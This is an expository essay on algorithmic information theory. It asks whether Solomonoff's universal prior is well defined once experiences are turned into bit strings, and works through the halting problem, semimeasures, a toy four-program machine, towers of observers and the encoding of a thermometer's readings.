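# Is the Universal Prior Well Defined over Observations?

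## The universal prior and what it would take for it to be well defined

The universal prior is a probability distribution over the strings of bits (zeros and ones) that an observer might receive. It gives higher probability to strings that short computer programs can produce. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed it in 1964 as a general foundation for prediction. In the procedure now called Solomonoff induction, a predictor conditions this distribution on the bits seen so far to get the probability of the next one.

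Opinions differ widely on the value of the universal prior. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it is a formal account of optimal inductive inference, which philosophers have lacked since Hume. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, holds that no universal method exists if such a method must both be computable and learn every computable pattern.

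Both sides of that dispute begin with bits. Observers begin with experiences, such as colours, sounds and the position of a needle on a dial, and the theory can be applied only after some procedure, called an observation process, turns these into a sequence of bits. Whether an observation process can give the universal prior a well-defined basis depends partly on the mathematics of the prior, which has to come first, and partly on what "well defined" means.

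### Strings, machines and the halting problem

A bit string is a finite row of zeros and ones, such as 0110. The empty string, which has no digits, also counts. If x is a bit string, then x0 and x1 are the strings formed by adding a 0 or a 1 to the end of x.

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer. A head moves along a tape of unlimited length, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, for any fixed procedure a person could follow, some Turing machine can produce the same result, so for most purposes "algorithm" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can read a description of any other Turing machine and behave as that machine would. An ordinary computer would be universal in this sense if its memory were unlimited, because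 it can run whatever program its owner loads.

Some computations never finish, and no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. This is the halting problem. Suppose there were such an algorithm. A programmer could then write a new program that takes the text of any program and uses the algorithm to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. The new program loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When run on its own text, it would stop if and only if it did not stop, so the algorithm cannot exist. Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but a program that is still running may or may not stop later.

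That lopsidedness gives rise to three grades of computability. A quantity is computable if an algorithm can calculate it to any required precision. It is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can approach it from below, with estimates that only rise, but without showing how close they are. It is limit-computable if an algorithm can produce guesses that settle on it but may go up and down on the way. For example, the function that gives 1 to every program that stops and 0 to the rest is lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can start with a guess of 0 for each program and raise it to 1 if the program stops. The function is not computable, because computing it would solve the halting problem. If the two values are swapped, the guesses start at 1 and fall to 0 for programs that stop. The swapped function is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable.

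### Coin flips on the input tape

Prediction calls for a monotone Turing machine, which reads its input tape and writes its output tape in one direction only, and has a separate work tape. It never revises what it has written, so more input can only lengthen the output. This fits a stream of observations, where new bits follow earlier ones without changing them.

From here on, a universal machine is a monotone machine that can imitate any other monotone machine after reading a suitable finite prefix. It must be able to detect where the prefix ends and the imitated machine's input begins. Levin (2010), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, the English translation of a 1971 dissertation, marks this boundary by writing each digit of the imitated machine's number twice and then adding 01. Machine number 101 therefore has the prefix 11001101,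 where the equal pairs give the digits and the first unequal pair marks the end.

Now let fair coin flips supply the input to a universal machine. The universal prior M gives to each string x the probability that the output begins with x. To calculate it, call a finite input p a minimal program for x if the machine prints something beginning with x after reading p, and would not do so after reading only part of p. Coin flips produce a particular p with probability one half for each of its digits, which is 2^(−length(p)). No minimal program for x can be the opening part of another, so these probabilities never overlap and one may simply add them:

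M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p for x.

A ten-digit program contributes 1/1024 and an eleven-digit program half as much. Short programs therefore contribute most of the total, although the coin makes all inputs of the same length equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations. Solomonoff induction predicts a 1 after x with probability M(x1)/M(x), and a 0 with probability M(x0)/M(x).

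The universal prior originated in Solomonoff's (1964) *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, which proposed four models of induction. One of them bases the probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. Solomonoff writes in the abstract, "Few rigorous results are presented." Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous in 1970 and 1971, first in a survey with A. K. Zvonkin and then in his dissertation under Andrei Kolmogorov.

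### A machine small enough to work by hand

A toy machine with four programs shows the mechanism. It is not universal, because it can imitate only four kinds of behaviour, but every number can be calculated exactly. The last three columns of the table give each program's contribution to the probabilities that the output begins with 0, with 00 and with 01.

| Program | Output | Probability | Begins with 0 | Begins with 00 | Begins with 01 |
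|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000… for ever | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0101… for ever | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 110 | a copy of the rest of the input | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| 111 | a single 0, then nothing | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 15/16 | 17/32 | 9/32 |

Summing over minimal programs gives the same totals. For the string 0, the minimal programs are 0, 10, 111 and 1100, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16.

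To predict the next bit, we divide the prior probability of the extended string by that of the string so far. After a 0, the toy prior gives another 0 a probability of 17/30 and a 1 a probability of 9/30. If a 1 comes next, it rules out the program for endless zeros. The alternating program then has eight times the weight of the copying program, so the next bit is 0 with probability 17/18. After 0101, that probability rises to 65/66. If the first bit had been a 1, only the copying program would have remained, and the toy prior would have given each later bit a probability of one half. A universal machine does better because it has a program for every computable pattern, not just two.

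The figures 17/30 and 9/30 leave 4/30 over, which comes from the program 111, since it prints 0 and then stops. In a measure, the empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to that of x. In a semimeasure, they may add up to less. The toy prior is a semimeasure, and so is M, because a universal machine also has programs that stop printing. How a predictor should treat the missing probability is a separate problem, which arises when a stream of observations can stop.

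It is easy to see what the toy's four programs do, but a universal machine has infinitely many programs. Some compute for a very long time between one output bit and the next, and because of the halting problem, there is no general way to test whether the next bit will come. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) explain in *Algorithmic probability* that this is why no algorithm can calculate the sum. An algorithm can still approach it from below by running the first program for one step, the first two programs for two steps and so on. Whenever an output starts with x, the algorithm adds the probability of the input that the machine has read, unless it has already counted that input. The total only rises, so M is lower semicomputable.

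The predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. Each prediction is a ratio of two values of M, and when the estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, the ratio can rise or fall. The predictions are only limit-computable; Sterkenburg credits Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter with proving in 2015 that they are not lower semicomputable.

### The mixture form and dominance

For any string, the toy prior's probability in the table is also the weighted average of the probabilities given by four semimeasures. The measure that gives probability 1 to the sequence 000… has weight 1/2, the measure that gives probability 1 to 0101… has weight 1/4, the fair-coin measure has weight 1/8, and the semimeasure that gives probability 1 to a single 0 with no further output has weight 1/8.

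The universal prior has the same structure on a larger scale. Sort the coin-flip inputs by the machine that their opening digits pick out. Each machine, fed with the remaining flips, yields some distribution over outputs, and Levin proved that the distributions which arise in this way are precisely the lower semicomputable semimeasures. M is therefore a weighted mixture of all of them:

M(x) = the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν,

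where every weight w(ν) is positive and the weights add up to no more than 1. In the version of the proof that Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, gives, the equation is exact, and w(ν) is the probability that random input begins with a code for a machine that generates ν. The more usual choice of weight is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. With those weights the mixture equals M only up to a constant factor, as Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, points out.

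A sum over deterministic programs can agree with a mixture of probabilistic hypotheses because a probabilistic belief can be made up of weighted deterministic possibilities. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of someone who knows that one of two doors hides a cat and the other a dog, and is 60 per cent confident that the cat is behind the first. This belief is probabilistic, but it consists entirely of two deterministic possibilities with weights attached. Likewise, the copying program in the toy machine is deterministic, but its output is as random as its input.

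From the mixture form comes the property on which nearly everything else rests. No term in the sum is negative, so striking out all the terms but one can only make the sum smaller:

M(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x) for every string x.

One prior dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability the other gives it. M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The toy prior, for example, gives each string at least 1/8 of the probability a fair coin would give it. With Levin's prefixes, the fraction for machine number i is roughly 1/i². The fraction depends on the hypothesis and the choice of universal machine but not on the string x, so it is the same for a million-bit string as for a one-bit string.

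An ordinary measure seems a more natural description of a stream of observations than a semimeasure, and Solomonoff did consider a mixture of the computable measures alone. Such a mixture dominates them just as well, but Hutter describes it as completely incomputable. No algorithm can list the computable measures or decide whether a given function is one, and Levin observes that no computable measure dominates all the others. An algorithm can list the monotone machines if they are allowed to stop producing output. Widening the class to the lower semicomputable semimeasures therefore yields a mixture that belongs to the class and that an algorithm can approach from below, but some probability is then missing. Sterkenburg regards the semimeasure as primarily a formal necessity whose interpretation remains in question.

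### When the predictions succeed

The main theorem about Solomonoff induction concerns bits that come from a computable measure, which may be any measure of that kind and which the predictor need not know. Call it μ. With μ-probability one, the probability that M gives to the next bit converges to the probability that μ gives to it. There is also a limit on the total error. Take the difference between M's probability for a 0 and μ's at each step, square it, average over the strings that μ might have produced by then, and add up the results over the whole infinite future. Hutter and colleagues, who credit the theorem to a paper of Solomonoff's from 1978, state that this sum is at most

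K(μ) · (ln 2)/2,

or about 0.35 times the description length of μ in bits. Rathmanner and Hutter give a slightly looser form, with an additive constant for the choice of machine. If μ has a description of 100 bits, the total is at most about 35, which means that M can be off by more than a tenth on no more than about 3,500 occasions on average, however long the sequence runs.

The proof relies mainly on dominance. Since M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x), the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) never exceeds K(μ) · ln 2, however long x is. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit. On average, each term is at least twice the squared error at that step. The expected total of the squared errors is therefore finite even over an infinite sequence, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

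The bound limits the total prediction error but not when the errors occur. A source that emits a million 0s and then only 1s has a short description, yet M will still predict another 0 with near certainty when the first 1 arrives. The predictor also cannot use K(μ) to find out how much error remains, because no algorithm computes K either. Finally, convergence is guaranteed only with probability one, so there may be exceptional sequences on which it fails.

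People disagree about whether the condition on μ is mild. Hutter points out that the computable measures include all of today's valid theories of physics. Sterkenburg considers the condition an inductive assumption like any other, and finds it hard to evaluate the claim that nature will only ever present us with computably generated sequences. Both remarks seem right, because the assumption is far weaker than those of ordinary statistics but is still an assumption about the source of the bits.

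Dominance also limits how much worse M can do than a rival predictor, with no assumption about the source. A predictor's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and its regret against a rival is its extra log loss over the same bits. On any string, the regret of M against the predictor that uses ν is at most −log w(ν), a constant. In the toy case, the total log loss on the sequence 0101… approaches but never exceeds 2 bits, the length of the program that prints the sequence. The guarantee is only relative, so if every rival does badly on some sequence, M may do badly too. M also has to be uncomputable to have these guarantees, since every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963.

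### Three questions about being well defined

"Is the universal prior well defined?" can mean any of three questions, and people who disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different ones.

The universal prior exists once a universal machine is fixed. Each string x has a definite set of minimal programs, and their probabilities have a definite sum, M(x), between 0 and 1. This sum is never zero, because a universal machine can imitate the machine that copies its input, so some program prints x. The ratio M(x1)/M(x) is therefore always defined. No algorithm can calculate these numbers, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them, but they are still definite, just as a particular program either stops or doesn't even though no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

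M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. There are infinitely many such machines, and each has its own M. Any two of these priors dominate each other, so they agree within constant factors, but the constants can be arbitrarily large. The case of two observers who choose different universal machines depends on how much that matters. Using a fair coin is also a choice, but it adds no arbitrariness beyond the choice of machine. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proved that one can replace the coin flips with any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, and the resulting priors, taken over all compatible universal machines, form the same class as before.

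The remaining question is whether there is a definite way to turn observations into the strings on which M is defined. Most of the literature starts with data that are already strings. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that one can restate classification and regression problems as sequence prediction, and Sterkenburg allows that the binary setting may have a claim to universality in so far as one can code other settings back into it. Both translate data that are already symbols into other symbols. Lang, taking up a point from a list of open problems by Wei Dai, grants that perceptions are "qualia" and that we do not know how to relate them to strings of symbols.

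Even where observations can be encoded as bit strings, there may be many possible encodings, and the choice can change the probabilities. Suppose an observer sees a lamp that is on today and on again tomorrow, and uses the toy machine to assign a probability to this. If 0 stands for "on", the record is 00 and the probability is 17/32. If 1 stands for "on", the record of the same events is 11, which only the copying program can print, and the probability is 1/32. With a universal machine, the two probabilities would be within a constant factor of each other, because it can simulate a machine that reverses every bit. But encodings can differ in far more complicated ways. The definition of M also does not specify whose distinctions the bits should record, and a more powerful observer distinguishes everything that a given observation process distinguishes and more, such as the lamp's brightness.

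Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Two observers could agree on a universal machine, and so on the value of M for every string, and still have no rule for turning the lamp into a string. The existence of M is not at issue in the eight cases that follow. Three of them (an observer who answers yes-or-no questions, a thermometer, and a coding of the observer's own states) concern how observations are turned into strings. One, in which observers use different machines, concerns the arbitrary choices. The other four concern the conditions under which the predictions succeed: the stream may stop, only some of its bits may follow a rule, its source may work against the predictor, or the predictor may be part of the world that produces the bits.

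## An observer who turns experience into yes-or-no answers

Near the end of his 2021 essay *On the Universal Distribution*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how anyone could get from experience to bits. People experience the world already sorted into objects, opportunities and threats, not as zeros and ones. One reply is to imagine a robot with cameras for eyes and a hard drive that stores the images, and to treat the task as predicting the stored colour values. Carlsmith is willing to start there but finds it unclear what the stored values would be in a human. They might be chemical reactions in the retina or patterns of firing neurons, and experience itself does not seem to divide into separate dots that one could number.

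In a comment beneath the essay, David Johnston proposes a way to get bits without the robot. An ordinary measurement, such as a person's height in centimetres, turns experience into something mathematical but ignores nearly everything else the person observes. Johnston instead suggests asking whether one's observations are like X or not like X, then asking the same about something else, and so on. Each answer adds one bit to a string, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

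No finite list of questions separates every pair of experiences that someone might want to tell apart. Johnston concedes this and suggests an idealisation in which the questions go on for ever and the observer cares less and less about the differences that remain. That seems reasonable if the important questions come early. But it is a claim about what the observer cares about, and it doesn't settle what the questions are asked about.

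### Why the process is not a Turing machine

Johnston points out that the question-asking process has no well-defined domain, meaning no definite set of possible inputs, because it starts with an experience rather than a string, as a Turing machine does. So although it resembles a monotone machine in producing one bit after another and never taking one back, it isn't one, and the theory of the universal prior doesn't apply to it directly. The process was supposed to solve the problem of getting from a vague domain to a mathematical one.

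*Algorithmic measurement procedures* (Solis-Labastida and Hirsch, 2019) models a measurement procedure as a Turing machine with extra instructions. Some of these are "reading actions", which check whether a statement about the world is true. The machine goes into one state if the statement is true, another if it is false, and a third if it cannot carry out the check. Everything else, including arithmetic, is ordinary computation. Johnston's process fits this model easily, because each question is a reading action followed by an instruction to write a digit.

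The table of rules in such a machine is a finite mathematical object, but the reading actions appear in it only as labels. Something outside the formalism has to determine how to perform them. Writing all the answers on the input tape in advance would make the process a genuine Turing machine, but a trivial one that copies its input, and somebody would still have to produce the answers.

The same difficulty arises if we instead represent each possible experience by a string and let the machine work on that. What the machine computes depends on the representation, even for numbers. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, considers a machine that doubles the number of strokes on its tape. If n strokes stand for the number n, the machine computes 2n. If n + 1 strokes stand for n, the same machine computes 2n + 1. Some representations can make an impossible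 task look easy. Boker and Dershowitz (2008), in *The Church-Turing Thesis over Arbitrary Domains*, describe a numbering in which programs that stop get even numbers and the rest get odd ones. A machine can then "solve" the halting problem by checking whether a number is even, but only because the numbering already encodes the answer.

One remedy is to allow only representations that an algorithm could carry out. Rescorla objects that this makes the analysis circular, because it explains computability in terms of a computable link between strings and numbers. Boker and Dershowitz answer that one should judge a whole set of functions under a single representation. A numbering of programs that makes halting easy to decide does not also let a machine run the programs from their numbers. Boker and Dershowitz prove that if a model of computation is no stronger than Turing machines under one representation,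 no other representation can make it stronger.

That answer works for numbers, programs and other domains whose members we could list. Boker and Dershowitz also require every member of the domain to have a distinct name, because nobody could refer to a nameless thing or repeat a computation on it. Nobody has shown that experiences meet these conditions. With numbers only the representation is in doubt, but with experiences we also lack the set to be represented.

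### One more question

Johnston's repair replaces the experience with another observer. Suppose we ask n questions, and a more powerful observer asks the same n and one more. The more powerful observer's record is a string of n + 1 bits, and its first n bits are our record. We can therefore describe our observation process as a Turing machine that takes the longer record and drops the last bit. This machine has a well-defined domain, the set of all strings of n + 1 bits.

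Take three questions about a room: whether the lamp is on, whether the door is open, and whether anyone else is there. We ask the first two, and the more powerful observer asks all three. The table shows the four cases in which the lamp is on.

| The room | More powerful observer's record | Our record |
|---|---|---|
| Door open, someone there | 111 | 11 |
| Door open, nobody there | 110 | 11 |
| Door shut, someone there | 101 | 10 |
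| Door shut, nobody there | 100 | 10 |

Each of our records corresponds to two of the more powerful observer's records, because we cannot tell an empty room from an occupied one. The machine that turns an entry in the second column into our record needs no information about lamps or doors, because it only has to copy two digits and stop.

Johnston adds that an observer can be more powerful in many other ways, as long as it can distinguish everything that our process distinguishes. But this general definition is too loose for the repair to work, because it guarantees that the finer record determines ours but not that an algorithm can compute ours from it.

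Suppose, for example, that we check the lamp every minute. A second observer makes the same checks but reverses the answer at minute k if computer program number k eventually stops. This observer also records the door correctly, and so distinguishes everything we do and more, but recovering our record from theirs would require solving the halting problem. If the lamp is always on, our record is an endless row of 1s, while no algorithm can produce the second observer's record. The repair therefore also requires that an algorithm can recover our record from the finer one, as dropping the last digit does.

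### The tower and its limit

The more powerful observer also needs a domain, and an observer with n + 2 questions can supply it. Repeating the step without end gives a tower of observers. Let B₁ be the set of one-bit strings, B₂ the set of two-bit strings, and so on. Each arrow below stands for dropping the last digit:

… → B₄ → B₃ → B₂ → B₁

The standard limit of such a tower is called the inverse limit. Each of its elements is a choice of one string from each level, such that dropping the last digit of any string gives the string on the level below. For example, one choice begins 1, 10, 101, 1011 and spells out an infinite sequence starting with 1011. These choices correspond one-to-one with infinite bit sequences, so the inverse limit is the set of all such sequences.

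A finite record x now stands for all the infinite sequences that begin with x. These divide, without overlap, into those that begin with x0 and those that begin with x1. Another answer can therefore refine an earlier record but never contradict it. This gives every observer in the tower a place in one consistent space of outcomes, the space on which the theory of the universal prior relies.

But the tower does not include probabilities. In the room, all four two-bit records could have probability 1/4, or one of them could have probability 1. If someone assigns probabilities at every level so that the probability of x is always the sum of those of x0 and x1, a theorem by Andrei Kolmogorov extends them to exactly one measure on the infinite sequences. The universal prior M fails this condition because it is only a semimeasure. If the more powerful observer uses M and we add up the probabilities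 over the digit we do not see, we get slightly less than the value of M for our own record.

The tower also has no first input. Every observer receives a string from the observer above, and none receives the room itself as input. An imaginary observer at the top, who has answered all the questions, would have an infinite sequence of bits, but that sequence would still be a record of answers. Some sequences in the limit may not even be possible records. If the first two questions are whether the door is open and whether it is shut, the second level contains the string 11, even though the answers 1 and 1 cannot both be right.

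Finally, the tower gives no reason to think that an algorithm could produce the answers. An algorithm can easily remove the last digit of a string, but that doesn't show how the digits were produced. There are uncountably many infinite sequences and only countably many algorithms, so most sequences in the limit are uncomputable. Carlsmith sees no good reason to rule out uncomputable worlds in advance, and suggests that one might use Solomonoff induction only for the share of one's confidence given to computable worlds. That is consistent, but it offers no method for the rest.

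### Whether the regress is vicious

Whether it matters that the tower never ends depends on what the tower is for. The regress causes no mathematical problem. The set of strings of n + 1 bits exists whether or not any observer records them, and we can define the function that drops the last bit without mentioning an observer higher up. Similarly, the number 5 is well defined even though every whole number has a successor.

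As an account of how experience becomes bits, the regress is vicious. Each step up to one of Johnston's more powerful observers explains only how to get a shorter record from a longer one, not how to get a record from a room. Similarly, if every map in a collection were copied from a more detailed one, nobody would ever have surveyed the land, even if every copy were perfect.

One can stop the regress by accepting some questions as basic. Solis-Labastida and Hirsch do this for measurement, with reading actions that a scientific community accepts as well defined and certain to give a result. Following the philosopher Carol Cleland, they argue that reading, writing and moving along a tape are no more basic than these, because they too are actions that people agree on and can learn to do in the same way. What counts as basic can change. Putting ten volts across a pair of wires was hard in the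 nineteenth century, but with a modern power supply it only takes connecting wires and pressing buttons.

If this is right, the universal prior is no worse off than the theory of computation itself, which also depends on some actions that people can perform without further instructions. However, Solis-Labastida and Hirsch do not allow an instruction to depend on the opinion of the person carrying out the procedure. An experimenter may not write down, on a scale of one to ten, how likely a storm is today, but may ask somebody else for a number and write that down. "Are my observations like X?" seems to break this rule, because the observer has to judge the likeness. Replacing it with a question that anyone could settle by a fixed routine, such as whether a lamp is on, makes the answer more definite but narrows what the record covers, which was Johnston's complaint about measuring one's height.

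The requirement that every question get an answer causes less trouble. Solis-Labastida and Hirsch give the example of waiting until your aunt arrives and then greeting her, a procedure that fails the requirement because she may never come, or you may not have an aunt. An observer who can tell that a check is impossible could write a third symbol. The universal prior allows this, since *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines it for output alphabets that need not be binary. An observer who keeps waiting is a harder case, because the record stops. Solis-Labastida and Hirsch also argue, by analogy with the halting problem, that no procedure can verify in every case whether a quantity is being measured, so the community cannot replace its judgement with a general test.

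Accepting basic questions therefore makes the bits definite for observers who agree on the questions, but it does not select one set of questions for everybody. Two communities with different basic questions may produce different strings in the same room.

### What an observer keeps by seeing less

For at least one kind of coarser record, we can use the universal prior without knowing whether someone else records more. This matters because, whatever we record, an observer higher in the tower might record more. If the prior applied only to the most detailed record, we could not use it for ours without knowing whether such an observer existed. The following derivation of the result, which is not Johnston's, needs little more than the dominance property.

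In the limit of the tower, dropping the last digit no longer means anything, because an infinite sequence has no last digit. A more powerful observer with an infinite record has to differ from us in some other way. Suppose this observer asks one extra question before each of ours, so that our bits are the second, fourth, sixth and so on in the finer record. Let M be the universal prior for the finer record. The prior for our own record, which we can call Q, comes from adding up M over all the possible values of the bits that we do not see. For a string x with the digits x₁ to xₙ,

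Q(x) = the sum of M(z₁x₁z₂x₂…zₙxₙ) over all choices of the unseen bits z₁ to zₙ.

Q is a semimeasure, because lengthening a string never increases the total probability that M gives to its continuations. It is also lower semicomputable, because the sum has finitely many terms and an algorithm can approach each of them from below.

To see that Q dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, take any such semimeasure ν on our bits. We can lift it to the finer record by filling every unseen place with a zero. The lifted version gives the string 0x₁0x₂…0xₙ the probability ν(x), and gives probability zero to any string that has a 1 in an unseen place. It is again a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so M dominates it with some fixed positive fraction w. The string 0x₁0x₂…0xₙ is one of those in the sum for Q(x), and therefore

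Q(x) ≥ M(0x₁0x₂…0xₙ) ≥ w · ν(x).

The fraction w may be smaller than the fraction for ν in the original prior, but only by a fixed factor, because the lifted version needs just one extra instruction to insert the zeros.

If we see only every second bit from the toy machine with four programs, the program for endless zeros still gives us endless zeros, but the program for 0101… gives us endless ones. The copying program still gives us fair coin flips. The program that prints a single 0 gives us nothing, because it stops before our first bit. Our first bit is therefore 0 with probability 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 and 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. The remaining 1/8 is the probability of the program that gives us nothing.

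When the machine is universal, Q is itself a universal prior, which is a stronger result than dominance. The machine and a filter that passes on only every second bit of its output together form a new monotone machine. This combined machine imitates any machine T when given the prefix for a machine that runs T and prints a zero before each of T's bits, because the filter removes the zeros and leaves T's output. The combined machine is therefore universal, and Q is its universal prior. Sterkenburg shows that the priors that come from universal machines of this kind are precisely the universal mixtures. The definition of "universal" matters here, since it varies in the literature and is not always clear, as *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) points out.

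The argument requires that any coarse record can be turned back into some finer record that would have produced it. This is impossible if the observer writes 0 whatever happens, because no finer record produces a 1. Summing M over everything this observer ignores gives zero probability to any string containing a 1, so the result cannot dominate even a fair coin.

Johnston's own example, dropping the last digit, also calls for a weaker claim. Here the coarser prior gives x the probability M(x0) + M(x1). Let μ be a computable measure, which M dominates with the fraction w(μ). Then

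M(x0) + M(x1) ≥ w(μ) · (μ(x0) + μ(x1)) = w(μ) · μ(x).

The last step works because μ is a measure. It can fail for a semimeasure, so this argument establishes dominance only over computable measures. In the toy case, the probability of a first 0 falls from 15/16 to 13/16 because the program that prints a single 0 never prints a second bit. The weaker claim is enough for prediction, since the main convergence theorem concerns only computable measures.

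### An observer who cannot be predicted

These results concern only the prior, not which answers actually arrive. Johnston objects that, as the number of questions grows without limit, the more powerful observer could be a randomiser at every step, giving an extra answer no better than a coin flip. Or it could be an anti-inductor, which works out which answer we think less likely and gives that one.

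Suppose that our record of the room is 10, and that the third question is whether someone else is there, to which we give a probability of 0.9. The more powerful observer's record is 100. We then ask the third question, get the answer 0, and give a probability of 0.8 to a 1 on the fourth. The next observer up has 1000. This could go on forever and the tower would still be consistent, because dropping the last digit of each observer's record gives the record of the observer below. In this kind of tower, the more powerful observer's extra answer is the next bit of our own record, so if we can never predict that observer, we can never predict what we will see.

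Johnston concludes that the story seems to require at least an assumption like "we can eventually predict the more powerful observer perfectly". For the universal prior, a natural reading is that the probability of the actual next answer, which is M(x1)/M(x) if that answer is 1 and M(x0)/M(x) if it is 0, tends to 1 as the record x grows. The toy prior does this on the sequence 0101…. The assumption puts no limit on how long the predictions take to become good, or on how bad the early ones can be.

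The assumption is nevertheless stronger than the convergence theorem's conclusion, since M's probabilities for a fair coin approach one half, not 1. Johnston proposes it tentatively and does not argue that a weaker one would be insufficient.

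## A thermometer: cutting a continuous quantity into bits

"Is the room at least 20 degrees?" is harder to settle than whether a lamp is on, which anyone can see by looking. If we treat the temperature as a real number, we have the definite input domain that experience lacked. But a real number is not made of bits, and an algorithm can access one only through approximations.

### Waiting at exactly 20 degrees

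Suppose an algorithm receives a list of increasingly accurate readings, the first within a tenth of a degree of the true temperature, the second within a hundredth, and so on. If the temperature is 20.03 degrees, the first reading may not settle the question, but the second must lie between 20.02 and 20.04, so the algorithm can then answer yes.

At exactly 20 degrees, every reading may be 20. Suppose the algorithm is asked whether the temperature is at least 20 degrees and answers yes after k readings. A temperature of 20 − 10^(−k) could have produced the same k readings, and for that temperature the right answer is no. But answering no would be wrong at 20, so an algorithm that never makes a mistake must wait forever there. Changing the question to "is it more than 20 degrees?" only changes which answer is unsafe, and moving the threshold to 20.5 makes the algorithm wait forever at 20.5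 instead. The algorithm also can't report that it is stuck, because a temperature a billionth of a degree above 20 causes a long wait that does eventually end.

### Why the problem is general

Hoyrup and Rojas (2007), in *Computability of probability measures and Martin-Löf randomness over metric spaces*, cite a classical result that every computable function on spaces like the real line is continuous. This is because an algorithm must produce each approximation to its output after reading only finitely many approximations to its input, and inputs close enough to the true one could have supplied the same approximations. So when the output is yes or no, the answer stays the same on a small interval around every temperature.

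It follows that the answer is the same at every temperature. Suppose instead that an algorithm answers at every temperature, always gives the same answer for the same temperature, and answers no at 10 degrees and yes at 30. Whatever it answers at the midpoint, one half of the range has different answers at its two ends. Halving that half in the same way, again and again, closes in on a single temperature c. The algorithm gives the same answer throughout some small interval around c, and after enough halvings the whole remaining range lies inside that interval. But the two ends of that range have different answers, which is a contradiction.

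The same is true of any connected space, meaning one that cannot be split into two separate open parts. The space of infinite bit sequences is different, because anyone can answer "is the third digit a 1?" by reading three digits. The most obvious encoding, an algorithm that gives every temperature exactly one bit sequence, therefore fails. Each bit would answer a yes-or-no question about the temperature, so all temperatures would get the same sequence.

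### Two acceptable answers near the boundary

One solution is to let the answers overlap. The algorithm may answer yes at any temperature above 19.9 and no at any temperature below 20.1. It waits for a reading with an error of at most 0.05, then answers yes if that reading is 20 or more and no otherwise. It always finishes and is never wrong by this relaxed standard. At exactly 20 degrees, however, its answer depends on which readings it receives.

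Repeating this step gives a full encoding. For temperatures from 0 to 30 degrees, a first bit of 0 places the temperature in the lower two thirds of the range, from 0 to 20, and a 1 places it in the upper two thirds, from 10 to 30. The next bit does the same within the range just chosen. The two options always overlap, so an algorithm can always choose a correct bit from a good enough reading. Because of the overlap, ten bits narrow the temperature only to about half a degree, whereas ten exact halvings would narrow it to 0.03 of a degree.

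The bigger problem is that one temperature now has several encodings. Two thermometers in a room at 15 degrees may record 01 and 10, and both are correct. The bits depend partly on the temperature and partly on how the instrument chooses between valid encodings, so a predictor using the universal prior M has to learn both. The convergence theorem applies only if the temperature and the instrument's choices together follow a computable measure.

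Schröder and Simpson (2006), in *Representing Probability Measures using Probabilistic Processes*, develop a general theory of such encodings, in which each point of a space may have many infinite strings as names. A random process writes a name symbol by symbol, and this determines a probability measure on the points. For several well-behaved kinds of space, they prove that every Borel probability measure (the standard kind) arises in this way. *Randomized Computation of Continuous Data* (2019) proves that a continuous map can turn fair coin flips into any such measure on a very wide class of spaces, although an algorithm may not be able to compute the map.

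So one redundant code works for every probability distribution over temperatures. M dominates every computable process that writes names in this code, but it is not such a process itself because it is only a semimeasure. It assigns some probability to records that stop, which give only a range of temperatures.

### Leaving the cut to the instrument

The same problem arises inside a digital thermometer that shows tenths of a degree, because it has to display either 19.9 or 20.0 when the temperature is 19.95. Once it displays a number, we can always tell whether that number is at least 20.0. The algorithm with overlapping answers also depends on an instrument to do this rounding, because the readings on its list are already rows of digits.

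In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argued that no physical device can make such a choice within a fixed time. He starts from the old story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay. If physics is continuous, the ass's position after an hour is a continuous function of where it started. Some starting points lead to one bale and some to the other, so some in between must leave the ass at neither. The same holds for any time limit and any continuous mechanism, including a thermometer's circuits. The problem remains even though 19.9 and 20.0 would both be acceptable readings, because the circuits may not settle on either in time.

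Adding a third display for "cannot decide" doesn't help, because the device must then decide whether to show it. Random vibration doesn't help either. Vibration makes a device hard to balance on purpose, but it is as likely to push the device into balance as out of it. In a computer that represents 0 by zero volts and 1 by five, an undecided circuit may put out 2.5 volts, which some parts of the machine treat as a 0 and others as a 1. Lamport lists video input among the places where this can happen.

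In practice, this repair requires only a short extra wait. With good circuit design, the probability that the device still has not settled falls exponentially with time and soon becomes negligible. The argument also depends on continuity, and Lamport admits that he has no general argument ruling out an escape through quantum measurement. More importantly, the repair means that the bits now record what the display showed, and the room's temperature becomes one of the things a predictor might infer from them.

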